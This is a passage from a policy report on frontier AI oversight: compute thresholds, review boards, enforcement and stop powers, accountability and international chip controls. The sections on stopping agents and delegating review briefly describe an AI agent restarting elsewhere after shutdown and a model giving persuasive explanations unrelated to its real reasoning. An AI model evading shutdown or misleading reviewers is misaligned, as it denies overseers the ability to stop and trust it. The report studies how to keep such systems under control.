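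*Certified Safe* has a looser version of this idea, in which the developer tells the regulator before retraining a model and repeats a sample of tests while the model is in service. It also describes two difficulties for any such plan. A small amount of retraining can remove a model's safeguards, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Models can also become more capable without any change by the developer, as when researchers found that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers. The plan would therefore have to list outside events that reopen the review, such as new software that lets the same model do much more.

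Experience with medical devices provides little evidence of how well this would work. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, according to Rost, but most were narrow systems, about three-quarters of them for radiology, and none used generative AI. Listing the possible changes is much easier for a program that reads X-rays than for one that writes software.

### What triggers a review

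Regulators need to decide which models require a license or review, ideally before training begins. The usual test is a compute threshold, which applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

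*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use a different trigger, tightening controls when a model reaches a given level of capability. Capability is closer to what matters, but Belfield explains that regulators have preferred computation because people often learn what a model can do only after training or even release, when someone may already have stolen it. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts.

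Compute thresholds have become less reliable as development methods have changed. Most training computation used to go into pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers now also gain a lot from reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks, and from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore gives pretraining computation as an example of a proxy that went wrong, although it still matters. The EU threshold counts the "cumulative" computation used for training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, thinks this wording would have to be stretched quite far to cover what makes reasoning models capable.

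Training also becomes more efficient. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.6 × 10^24 in four years, which is below even the EU's threshold. Models trained on specialised data can be dangerous with even less computation, so the US order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

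Finally, developers may find it easier to hide large training runs. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that new methods could let them spread frontier-scale training over many scattered machines, and that a regulator who found one of them might be unable to prove what it was part of. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less convincing if distributed training or algorithms improved significantly.

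A third possible trigger is the developer's size, measured by its spending or its total stock of chips. Size is easy to establish in advance and does not depend on how the company trains a particular model. But this trigger would cover many harmless products from large companies and miss a small laboratory with a dangerous biological model.

These triggers have different weaknesses, so a scheme could use each where it works best. Large developers would have to give notice of their plans, training runs above a compute threshold would need permission, and what a developer may do with the finished model would depend on test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that any law that sets a threshold should allow it to be changed.

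### Large companies and new entrants

Critics fear that licensing would protect companies already ahead. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over many products, and regulators tend to approve familiar applicants faster and with less evidence. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Senate in 2023 that he favoured licensing, a position consistent with both sincere concern about safety and an interest in keeping rivals out.

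*Certified Safe* calls the cost of review for small companies a "shallow" problem, because its proposed threshold exempts small projects and anyone able to spend a billion dollars on training can afford a review. It proposes subsidies for the few small companies that are not exempt.

This reply depends on frontier training staying expensive. The same report cites a forecast that training a model as capable as one at the 10^26 threshold, which cost more than $150 million in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028. A $5 million review would add 0.5% to the cost of a billion-dollar run but would cost five times as much as a million-dollar one. Raising the threshold would spare small developers but exempt more of the dangerous models from review. The incumbency problem is therefore minor only while few organisations can build dangerous models. Once many can, the regulator would have to charge fees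 in proportion to the size of the project and pay for much of the testing itself.

### Who sits on the review body

A review body examines evidence about a proposed step and either advises on it or decides whether it can go ahead. *Certified Safe* proposes a board for each major project, made up of independent machine-learning experts, senior officials and any consultants the board asks for. The board could refuse permission at every approval stage.

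Research ethics boards are a useful comparison because they can already block research. In the United States, such a board must approve most federally funded research on people before it starts. Federal regulations known as the Common Rule require at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest may not take part in a review. The board decides by a majority of those present, and the university or hospital cannot overrule a refusal. Researchers also need the board's approval before changing a study, except to remove an immediate hazard to participants.

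An AI review body could copy most of this, but three features would need to change. Many ethics boards belong to the institution whose research they review, whereas Rosenbacke and colleagues want outside checkers whom the developer neither pays nor controls. The Common Rule directs boards to disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, because their job is to protect participants. For frontier AI, most of the possible harm would fall on people outside the research, so those effects would be the main subject of the review. Under the Common Rule's fast procedure for minor matters, a single reviewer may approve a study but may not refuse it. For irreversible steps, it would be safer to let a single reviewer send an application to the full board but allow only the full board to approve it.

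Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, cite ethics boards as a precedent for an "institutional veto" over military uses of AI research. They would limit the veto to triggers defined in advance, allow appeals, and give people likely to be harmed the same voting power as technical experts. In their simple model, a veto greatly increases restraint, but the model assumes full enforcement, so it cannot show that a real veto would be enforced.

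A regulator that knows less than the companies may come to rely on them, which can lead to regulatory capture, where a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates. Only about 5% of people with doctorates in AI work in government, according to *Certified Safe*. Fees from developers could pay for better salaries, just as fees from manufacturers cover about half of the FDA's budget for medical product safety. But the regulator would then depend on the companies' money. The danger would be smaller if the legislature set a compulsory levy that did not vary with the regulator's decisions. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest rotating officials between roles and making them wait before they take jobs in the industry.

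### One veto or a majority

The voting rule affects how often the body approves dangerous models and how often it refuses safe ones. Suppose that each of five members recognises 70% of dangerous models and wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent. The last column of the table shows the value of the review in the earlier example. In that example, 90% of models are safe, a safe model is worth 8 after review, a dangerous one causes a loss of 50, and a refusal is final.

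| Objections needed to refuse | Dangerous models approved | Safe models refused | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any member has a veto) | 0.2% | 41% | 4.2 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 8.1% | 6.5 |
| 3 (simple majority) | 16.3% | 0.9% | 6.3 |

A single veto almost eliminates wrongful approvals but blocks two safe models in five. It is hardly better than releasing every model without review, which was worth 4. Of the three rules, a simple majority is best if the loss is below about 40, two objections are best between 40 and about 830, and a single veto is best above that. A loss of 830 is 83 times the benefit of releasing a safe model immediately, which is a plausible estimate for a pandemic or a permanent loss of control.

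A single veto also does less harm if developers can reapply after a refusal. If a safe model were always approved on the second attempt, at a further loss of 2, the single veto would be worth about 6.5. But repeated attempts also make it more likely that a dangerous model is approved. Under the two-objection rule, a dangerous model resubmitted unchanged ten times would have a 27% chance of approval, so the body should require new evidence before it votes again.

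These figures assume that every member can recognise every danger. In practice, a biologist might be the only member who can see that a model could help someone make a pathogen. Under majority rule, the other four would usually outvote the biologist, and the body would approve nearly all such models. A veto would stop at least 70% of them. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where controllers at each station report in turn and one "no-go" holds the launch. That rule makes sense because each station watches a different system and a hold is usually short.

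A review body could let any member impose a brief hold, perhaps of two weeks, to gather evidence on a specific danger. After that, it could require two votes to refuse permission. For an open-weight release of a very capable model, one unresolved objection might be enough to refuse. But no voting rule helps if all the members rely on the same company test and that test misses the danger. Giving the body its own testers and full access to the model may do more good than adding members.

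### Using AI to keep up

Reviewers have to work fast enough for their decisions to be useful. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. If AI shortens building time but not checking time, reviewers will either delay every model or examine each one less thoroughly. The volume of evidence is already large. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations for incidents similar to what OpenAI had disclosed. At five minutes each, one person would need more than six years of full-time work to read them.

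AI systems could do some of this reading, but a reviewer may be unable to tell whether an AI's judgement is sound, or whether the AI shares the faults of the model under review. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on administrative law, where legislatures and courts have to supervise agencies that know more than they do. They give an agency a limited task and a clear principle to follow, require it to explain its decisions, and let the public comment. Caputo suggests that an AI could, on similar terms, research and propose the threshold at which a model needs a full evaluation, though an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the proposal. Humans might have to make most of the decisions about the most critical risk thresholds.

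Requiring reasons gives weaker protection here because a model can produce a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's internal workings will help. Until they do, reviewers should mainly delegate tasks whose results they can check. A person can read a suspicious passage in minutes once an AI has found it, but nobody can confirm an AI's report that 141,000 transcripts contain nothing suspicious without repeating the search. Reviewers could still estimate how many incidents the AI misses by planting some known ones among the transcripts.

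An AI system could be allowed to put an application on hold by raising an objection, since a mistaken objection would take people a few days to review. The system should not be able to approve an irreversible step, and the regulator should avoid relying on a system from the company whose model is under review.

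## Proposed powers to stop, and who answers for using them

A company may ignore a review body's refusal, or the body may approve a model and later find that it made a mistake. In both cases, somebody needs the power to make the company stop. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) is still the most influential account of how a regulator should use such powers.

### The escalation ladder

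Ayres and Braithwaite arrange a regulator's powers in a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, followed by warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of a licence and, at the top, permanent loss of it. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company does not cooperate, and comes back down when it does. Different industries need different rungs. For a frontier developer, the ladder might look like this:

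- Question: an inspector asks why the logs of a training run have a gap.
- Warning: the regulator explains in writing which rule the company has broken and sets a date for fixing the problem.
- Order: the regulator tells the company to pause the run until the logging works, and fines it if it refuses.
- Suspension: the company may not train or release large models for a set period.
- Loss of licence: the company has to give up frontier development.

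Most cases should end on the lowest rungs of the enforcement ladder, which use few resources and bring in information. In the coal mine and nursing home inspections that Braithwaite watched, friendly inspectors learned much more than confrontational ones, because managers would take the friendly ones aside and point out a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix.

A company can safely ignore a regulator's question if nothing worse will follow. Negotiating serves it better than complying at once, because it postpones the expense and may reduce it. Companies also have little reason to listen to a regulator whose only power is drastic. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of an agency that can punish a television station only by taking it off the air, which politicians would not tolerate for a small offence. An AI regulator that could only close down a company with hundreds of millions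 of users would have the same problem.

Some evidence suggests that regulators with strong powers can be gentle. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a study of 96 Australian regulators, which found that one group hardly ever used its enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or halting production on an oil rig. The data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals, and a regulator may also leave a power unused out of timidity. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that Switzerland's financial supervisor never used its strongest power on Credit Suisse before the bank collapsed in 2023.

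### A rung for emergencies

Escalating step by step takes time. If a company gets a week to respond to a question, another to respond to a warning and a third to respond to an order, the regulator cannot suspend it until day 21. That is soon enough to deal with a faulty bookkeeping assistant, but too late to stop a company that plans to publish dangerous model weights tomorrow. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, make the general point that step-by-step escalation may not be feasible for potentially catastrophic risks, and that the regulator may have to go straight to the higher levels.

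*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares several emergency powers of varying strength that legislators have created in other fields. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to act. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order when there is no time to sue, but the order lasts at most 60 days. The aviation regulator can ground a whole class of aircraft before anyone knows the cause of a crash, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

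Going to court first would usually be too slow for these AI harms. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 but not enacted, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to cut off access to a model or shut it down after a defined type of incident. This power would suit a hosted model that has started to misbehave. To stop a dangerous release of model weights, the Secretary would need the power to act before any incident, on evidence that the release was about to happen.

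An order to one company may not be enough to stop an AI agent. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene: the model, its connections to other tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different firms often control them. If the model's provider stops answering requests, instructions the agent has already sent may still take effect. If a customer shuts down the agent's program, it can start again elsewhere. An emergency order therefore has to name everyone who must act and in what sequence, and somebody has to confirm that the agent has stopped.

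Stopping a system abruptly can also cause harm. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec responding to a fire on a parked oil train shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. The locomotive had been supplying the air brakes. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people. An AI agent halted halfway through reconfiguring a power grid might leave the grid worse off than if the agent had finished, so developers need to plan a safe way to stop the agent before they deploy it.

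Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, cases such as fraud and deepfakes mostly lacked the legal authority for it, while cases involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means. Reported incidents are not a representative sample, and deciding what could have stopped a system takes some guesswork. Still, the pattern suggests that a new legal power would do little about agents unless developers also had to build in ways to stop them.

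### When fines are not enough

Whether a fine deters a company depends on how likely the company is to be caught. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a company could earn an extra $2 billion by skipping a required review and releasing its model before a rival does. If the regulator has a 20% chance of finding out, the fine must exceed $10 billion to deter the company. At a 5% chance it must exceed $40 billion, and at 80% it must exceed only $2.5 billion. Better detection can therefore replace much larger fines.

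The penalty includes everything the company loses when the regulator catches it. If the regulator also confiscates the $2 billion, the fine itself only has to exceed $8 billion.

Fines fail to deter when the necessary penalty is more than the law allows or the company can pay. For example, EU law caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion would pay at most $1.5 billion. If the chance of detection were 20%, that fine would deter only violations that gained the company less than $300 million. Raising the cap would help only until the fine bankrupted the company. A developer that expected its next model to put it permanently ahead of its rivals might value that lead at $1 trillion. At the same chance of detection, the penalty would have to be above $5 trillion, which no company could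 pay.

The formula also assumes someone at the company does the calculation. Some companies break rules through incompetence, or because their executives are sure the regulator is wrong. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want regulators to have sanctions that incapacitate a company, such as suspending its licence, as well as sanctions that deter. A fine also cannot undo an irreversible harm, even if the company pays it in full.

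A stop order can work in all of these cases, because it prevents the step instead of changing what the step is worth to the company. But the regulator has to know about the step in time. With a 20% chance of detection, it would miss four out of five secret violations.

### A named owner, a supervisor and two clocks

People inside a company will usually be the first to know about a dangerous step. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations give away control of AI one delegation at a time, until nobody can say no. They want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or deploys frontier systems to answer three questions in public, and they propose one measure for each. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

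First, every consequential decision would have a named owner, who must be one person rather than a committee and senior enough to answer for it. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Afterwards, it would add what happened. The records would also cover earlier choices, such as which incidents the company classed as minor, because these may determine the release decision long before the release date. Each AI agent would also have a named owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date, after which it would stop unless somebody renewed it.

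If the decision leads to serious harm, a public review examines whether the owner disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings. It does not judge the owner by the outcome, because that would encourage managers to avoid hard decisions, much as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

The second measure is a supervisor, an independent team that works inside the developer with an employee's access. Embedded evaluators have that access, but Rosenbacke and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had said which outsider could stop its work. All participating developers would pay into a common fund for supervisors, so that none paid its own directly. A concern would go to a named executive, then the board, then an independent body, with a deadline at each stage. Someone the company could not dismiss would have the power to halt training runs above a compute threshold,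 releases of models above a stated capability level, and the use of autonomous agents outside a test environment.

The third is to publish two lengths of time for each new generation of models. Time to build is how long it takes from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents were fixed beforehand. Comparing the two shows whether checking is keeping up with development. Neither shows that a model is safe, because the length of a review doesn't determine its quality.

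A developer builds up "review debt" when it trains or deploys a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the important problems and uncertainties of the last one. Suppose a developer finishes a model every three months and one team needs four months to review each. The team finishes reviewing the first model in month 7, four months after the model was ready. It finishes reviewing the fourth in month 19, seven months after that model was ready, and by then the developer has finished two more. A second team would stop the delay from growing, but the developer would still finish each model a month before the review of the previous one was complete.

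A developer would therefore also set and publish a rule in advance for what reviewers must complete before the next step can begin. The developer would have to pause until they had completed it, whatever the ratio between the clocks.

### From publication to contract to law

These measures would come in stages. A developer could start on its own by publishing its decision summaries, its two clocks, its rule for pausing and a list of who holds which powers. To count as a real answer, the published material would have to name a person, give a date and a number that others can measure, and either identify a stop power that someone has used or tested or admit that nobody has done so. Next, developers would sign a contract giving the supervisor power to stop them. The stops on training and release would take effect only once an agreed number of developers had signed, so that none had to slow down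 alone. Legislation would come last.

Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a contract is weakest when it is most needed, because a company facing a costly stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. They also accept that supervisors would depend on the company for information and often for expertise, and that companies would try to manipulate the clocks. They concede that large developers could absorb the costs more easily than small ones, and that none of this works if a system cannot be shut down. A contract between rivals might also provoke competition lawsuits, like the one filed over the developers' public agreement to slow their work.

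The proposal is untested. Its authors list fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, but present them as illustrations, not as evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review, which is a reason to be careful with their claim that keeping such records would not slow companies down. That interest has less bearing on the case for a supervisor whom the company cannot dismiss.

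### Explaining a decision and facing consequences

Publishing the owner's name does not make the owner accountable. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify what they did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens argues that answerability, which means explaining and being questioned, amounts to accountability only if consequences are possible, though they need not be formal or happen every time.

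Suppose an executive releases a model over the objections of the company's safety team. If the company publishes the executive's reasons, it is being transparent, but this gives no one the right to question them. If a regulator can summon the executive and demand a better explanation, the executive is answerable. If the regulator can then bar the executive from approving further releases, the executive is accountable.

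*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats responsibility first as a duty to give reasons, with blame following only if the reasons fail. An executive who weighed the evidence properly should be able to defend a decision that turned out badly. Accountability also has to rest with a human. *No One to Blame* (2026) notes that an AI agent has no concept of punishment and cannot learn from sanctions, so holding the agent accountable leaves nobody to face the consequences.

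Supporters of "permissionless innovation" would leave much of this to the market. As *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes their view, customers act as the forum that holds developers to account, and they punish a bad developer by refusing to deal with it. That is a reasonable way to discipline the seller of a bookkeeping assistant, but it does not help someone who was never the developer's customer and is injured by a stranger using its published weights.

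### Protecting staff who object or report

Employees who see a danger can refuse to take part, stop the work, or tell someone outside. US law lets workers refuse a task that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury, but the plant can keep running after they refuse. After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. Toyota goes further by letting any worker on its production line pull a cord that stops the whole factory, and it forbids anyone from punishing them for it.

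Rosenbacke and colleagues want similar protection for people who challenge an AI decision. The challenger's pay and promotion should not depend on the decision going ahead, and only the supervisor should see the challenger's name. Protection also has to cover reports to the regulator, including those from employees who had good grounds but turned out to be wrong. If protected reports raised the chance of detection from 20% to 50%, the penalty needed to deter the $2 billion violation would fall from $10 billion to $4 billion.

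People may not use a stop power even when they have one. In February 2026, a man became trapped in an escalator at a station in Massachusetts, and for more than twenty minutes passengers went by without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another passenger in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Stop powers can also be misused. Perez, who tells the escalator story, reports that one British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in a year.

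Two escalator accidents are weak evidence, but rehearsing a stop takes little effort. A developer could let any engineer pause an agent or a release for a day. A named manager would then have to confirm or lift the pause and give written reasons, and the developer would punish only people who acted in bad faith.

### Checks on the enforcer

Officials can also be wrong to order a stop, and the harm may outlast the order. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department replaced it with another to the same effect, and an appeal court later held that this was not contempt. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, though not all of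 this can be attributed to the moratorium, since it followed a huge oil spill.

The first check is how much evidence a stop requires. A stop is worth ordering when the chance of harm times the loss exceeds the cost of stopping. Suppose a model might cause a loss of $10 billion, and keeping it offline costs $10 million a day. A three-day stop costs $30 million, so it is justified if the chance of harm is above 0.3%. A 60-day stop costs $600 million, which raises the threshold to 6%. One official could therefore order a very short stop on a credible but unconfirmed report, while a longer stop should require better evidence and agreement from more people. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly propose a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend.

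The proposals also include a fast right of appeal. How far an order applies during the appeal should depend on what the company wants to do. A tribunal could let a hosted service continue with fewer users or weaker tools while it hears the case. An order against publishing weights has to stay in force until the tribunal decides, because a ruling against the company could not undo publication.

The enforcer should publish its reasons, or give them to a judge if publication would reveal a weakness that others could exploit. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also require the enforcer to record its decisions not to act and submit them for review. Officials would have less reason to delay a stop, since they would have to answer for waiting too.

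An expiry date forces the enforcer to justify an order again or let it lapse. If officials are late to renew it, a company could publish dangerous weights as soon as the order ends. This risk is much smaller if publication also needs a licence, because the company would then return to the ordinary review. The order should also state what the company has to show before it can resume. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, guidelines and company policies and found that none gives a complete account of when a stopped system may restart.

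### How a government could abuse the power

A government with the power to stop AI could use that power against a company that had criticised it, or to help a favoured competitor. It could also halt private developers while its own military and intelligence agencies carried on, and end up as the only organisation with frontier models.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree whenever someone can interfere with them unchecked, even if that person never does. Rost is writing about a superintelligent AI in government, but the idea applies equally to a human official who can close any AI company at will. Rost also cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and to expand.

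Ayres and Braithwaite take the danger seriously and want the state to cap sanctions and limit the offences that can attract them. They also want companies to keep a right of appeal to independent courts, and would give public-interest groups a formal role in regulation. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, argues that without some third party, money will capture and corrupt the regulator. Such a group could object to favouritism as well as excessive force.

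These checks work fairly well against an unjustified order that officials issue openly, but much less well against informal pressure. The Australian Broadcasting Tribunal, which could revoke licences but hardly ever did, had a reputation for "regulation by raised eyebrows". An official who can suspend a developer's licence might only have to mention that some of its model's political answers are unwelcome, and a court would have no order to review. The credible threat that makes milder enforcement steps work also makes this kind of pressure effective. A law could limit the power to listed dangers and require officials to record every request they make to a developer, but it would be hard to prove that an unrecorded conversation took place.

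In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) suggests that practitioners liked the pyramid partly because it endorsed the professional autonomy they wanted. Their enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence that giving them so much discretion is safe.

Governments without a dedicated power to stop AI deployments may improvise one. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, it used export controls and disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected, but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. A statute with listed grounds, time limits and appeals would be harder to abuse than improvised powers, provided it replaced them rather than adding to them.

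The checks are weakest for the government's own systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues think that defence and intelligence systems pose the greatest danger of irreversible harm, and that their records are the least likely to be made public. They would require decision records for these programmes too, with the contents kept secret where necessary but not the fact that a record exists, and they suggest that legislatures make funding conditional on keeping the records. A legislative committee could then question the officials in charge and cut their budget, but a budget vote is far too slow to stop a system in an emergency.

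## Oversight across borders: chips, inspection and agreements

A government's stop order applies only to people and machines under its control. If the United States orders a developer to halt a training run, the developer may try to move the work abroad, a Chinese rival can continue its own run, and anyone who already has a copy of the weights can keep using them.

How much oversight across borders matters depends on the source of the danger. A national order can deal with a fault in one company's hosted agents. But if any model above a certain level of capability would be dangerous, stopping one country's developers only delays the harm. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught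 up. They estimated that a joint American and Chinese pause with no enforcement elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years. These figures are rough, and the distance between the leading countries keeps changing. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so they conclude that it must cover every country.

### A worldwide ceiling on training

Their draft agreement is meant to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Like the EU's AI Act, the agreement uses training computation as a stand-in for capability:

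- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no permission.

Under the draft, any unauthorised run above these limits is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove the developer's intent. The ceiling is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Among open-weight models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the ceiling allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. People could keep using existing models, but could train them further with no more than 10^23 operations.

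Governments would enforce the ceiling by controlling the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a monitored site. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need four years to perform 10^24 operations but only about two weeks to pass 10^22, so inspectors could easily miss small runs that require approval.

Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence work. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of internationally controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips. The United States and China would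 each check the other's compliance independently.

The most contentious part of the agreement is a limit on research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and less than one after three to give the same protection, and inspectors would then have to search for home computers. The agreement therefore restricts research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or training more efficient. Officials would interview the researchers able to do such work, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. The research limit would be much harder to verify than the chip limit, because someone can work out a better algorithm without a data centre.

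### Why control has to come before the model exists

Barnett, who co-wrote the draft agreement, says that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A cluster of 16 has 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to run a dangerous model the size of today's leading open models.

Inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of very large sites while a model is in training, but once it exists they have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy. The developer also has all the chips it used for training, and if each copy needs eight, 100,000 chips can run 12,500 copies at once. Barnett worries especially about models that can do AI research, because copies of them could discover more efficient training methods without another large training run.

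Inspectors may have little time to intervene. Running at half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the proposed ceiling in just over two days, and 100,000 would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 23 days; newer chips are faster. Inspectors who visited quarterly would usually find such a run only after it had finished, so they would need to be on site permanently or have instruments that report continuously.

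Building a large data centre gives earlier warning, but chips that run permitted models can be switched to training a forbidden one by the next day. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could use this to break out of the agreement quickly. A breakout might take a decade or more if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, but the draft leaves the chips and factories in place so that people can keep using existing AI.

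Limiting only training assumes that existing models are safe to run. If a model already in use could do enough AI research to speed up development substantially, a ceiling on training would come too late to prevent that model from being built, and governments would also have to monitor how people run models.

### Keeping the option open

Barnett does not ask governments to impose a halt now. He makes five recommendations that would let them impose one later:

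- Find out where existing AI chips are, enforce export controls, and require new chips to report their location. Small users would rent computing power instead of buying chips.
- Keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, and export the machinery only to countries likely to accept verification.
- Pay for research on monitoring that can distinguish training from running a model, and make it robust enough to resist attacks by governments.
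- Require developers to report capabilities, incidents and their stocks of chips, protect whistleblowers, and consider placing permanent inspectors in companies.
- Start diplomacy between the United States and China, for example by exchanging the locations of major data centres.

Barnett describes the present burden of these measures as relatively small, which is most plausible for reporting and diplomacy. Pushing small users towards rented chips would make universities and start-ups more dependent on a few cloud companies, some of which build frontier models themselves. But a government could relax a sales restriction in a day, whereas chips would be very hard to recover once they had spread.

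### Chips that need permission to run

A hardware licence would build part of the enforcement into the chip. The authority issues a digitally signed permit for a certain amount or type of computation. The chip checks the signature and measures its computation against the permit. When the permit runs out, the chip stops until the authority renews it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses components such mechanisms might need, including secure meters, counters that only go up, and protection against tampering.

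*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that can monitor everything going in and out. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The second processor could prove to a rival state that a developer had used less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model.

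The second processor could also block the chip unless its owner regularly installed an update, perhaps every three months. Three months would be too long on its own, because a government that seized 100,000 chips just after an update could finish a 23-day training run two months before the next update was due. Petrie and colleagues would make the interval adjustable, and a permit could also limit the number of operations.

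Some of the underlying technology is already on sale. "Confidential computing" encrypts data inside a chip and can verify some facts about how the chip is working. In April 2025, the version for AI chips did not yet support work spread across several chips. Barnett wrote in 2026 that monitoring mechanisms still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical attacks by states as an open problem. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. New designs would also not affect the chips that companies have already bought.

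It would also be hard to agree on who renews the permits. If only the United States could renew them, it could switch off Chinese data centres during a trade dispute. A May 2026 analysis from Fudan University describes Chinese concern about tampering and hidden backdoors in American chips. If each country could renew its own permits, the permits would restrain neither. If renewal required both, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design so that anyone could inspect it, and suggest a category of "irrevocably allowed workloads" that no authority could later block. These could include running existing models, if everyone agreed the models were safe.

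### What nuclear inspectors can measure

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Belfield proposes an equivalent body for AI that would monitor national regulators. Countries without a certified regulator would not be allowed to import advanced chips.

The IAEA's inspections depend on a time and an amount of nuclear material, called a "significant quantity". *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* quotes the agency's glossary, which defines this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, including what a bomb-maker would lose in processing.

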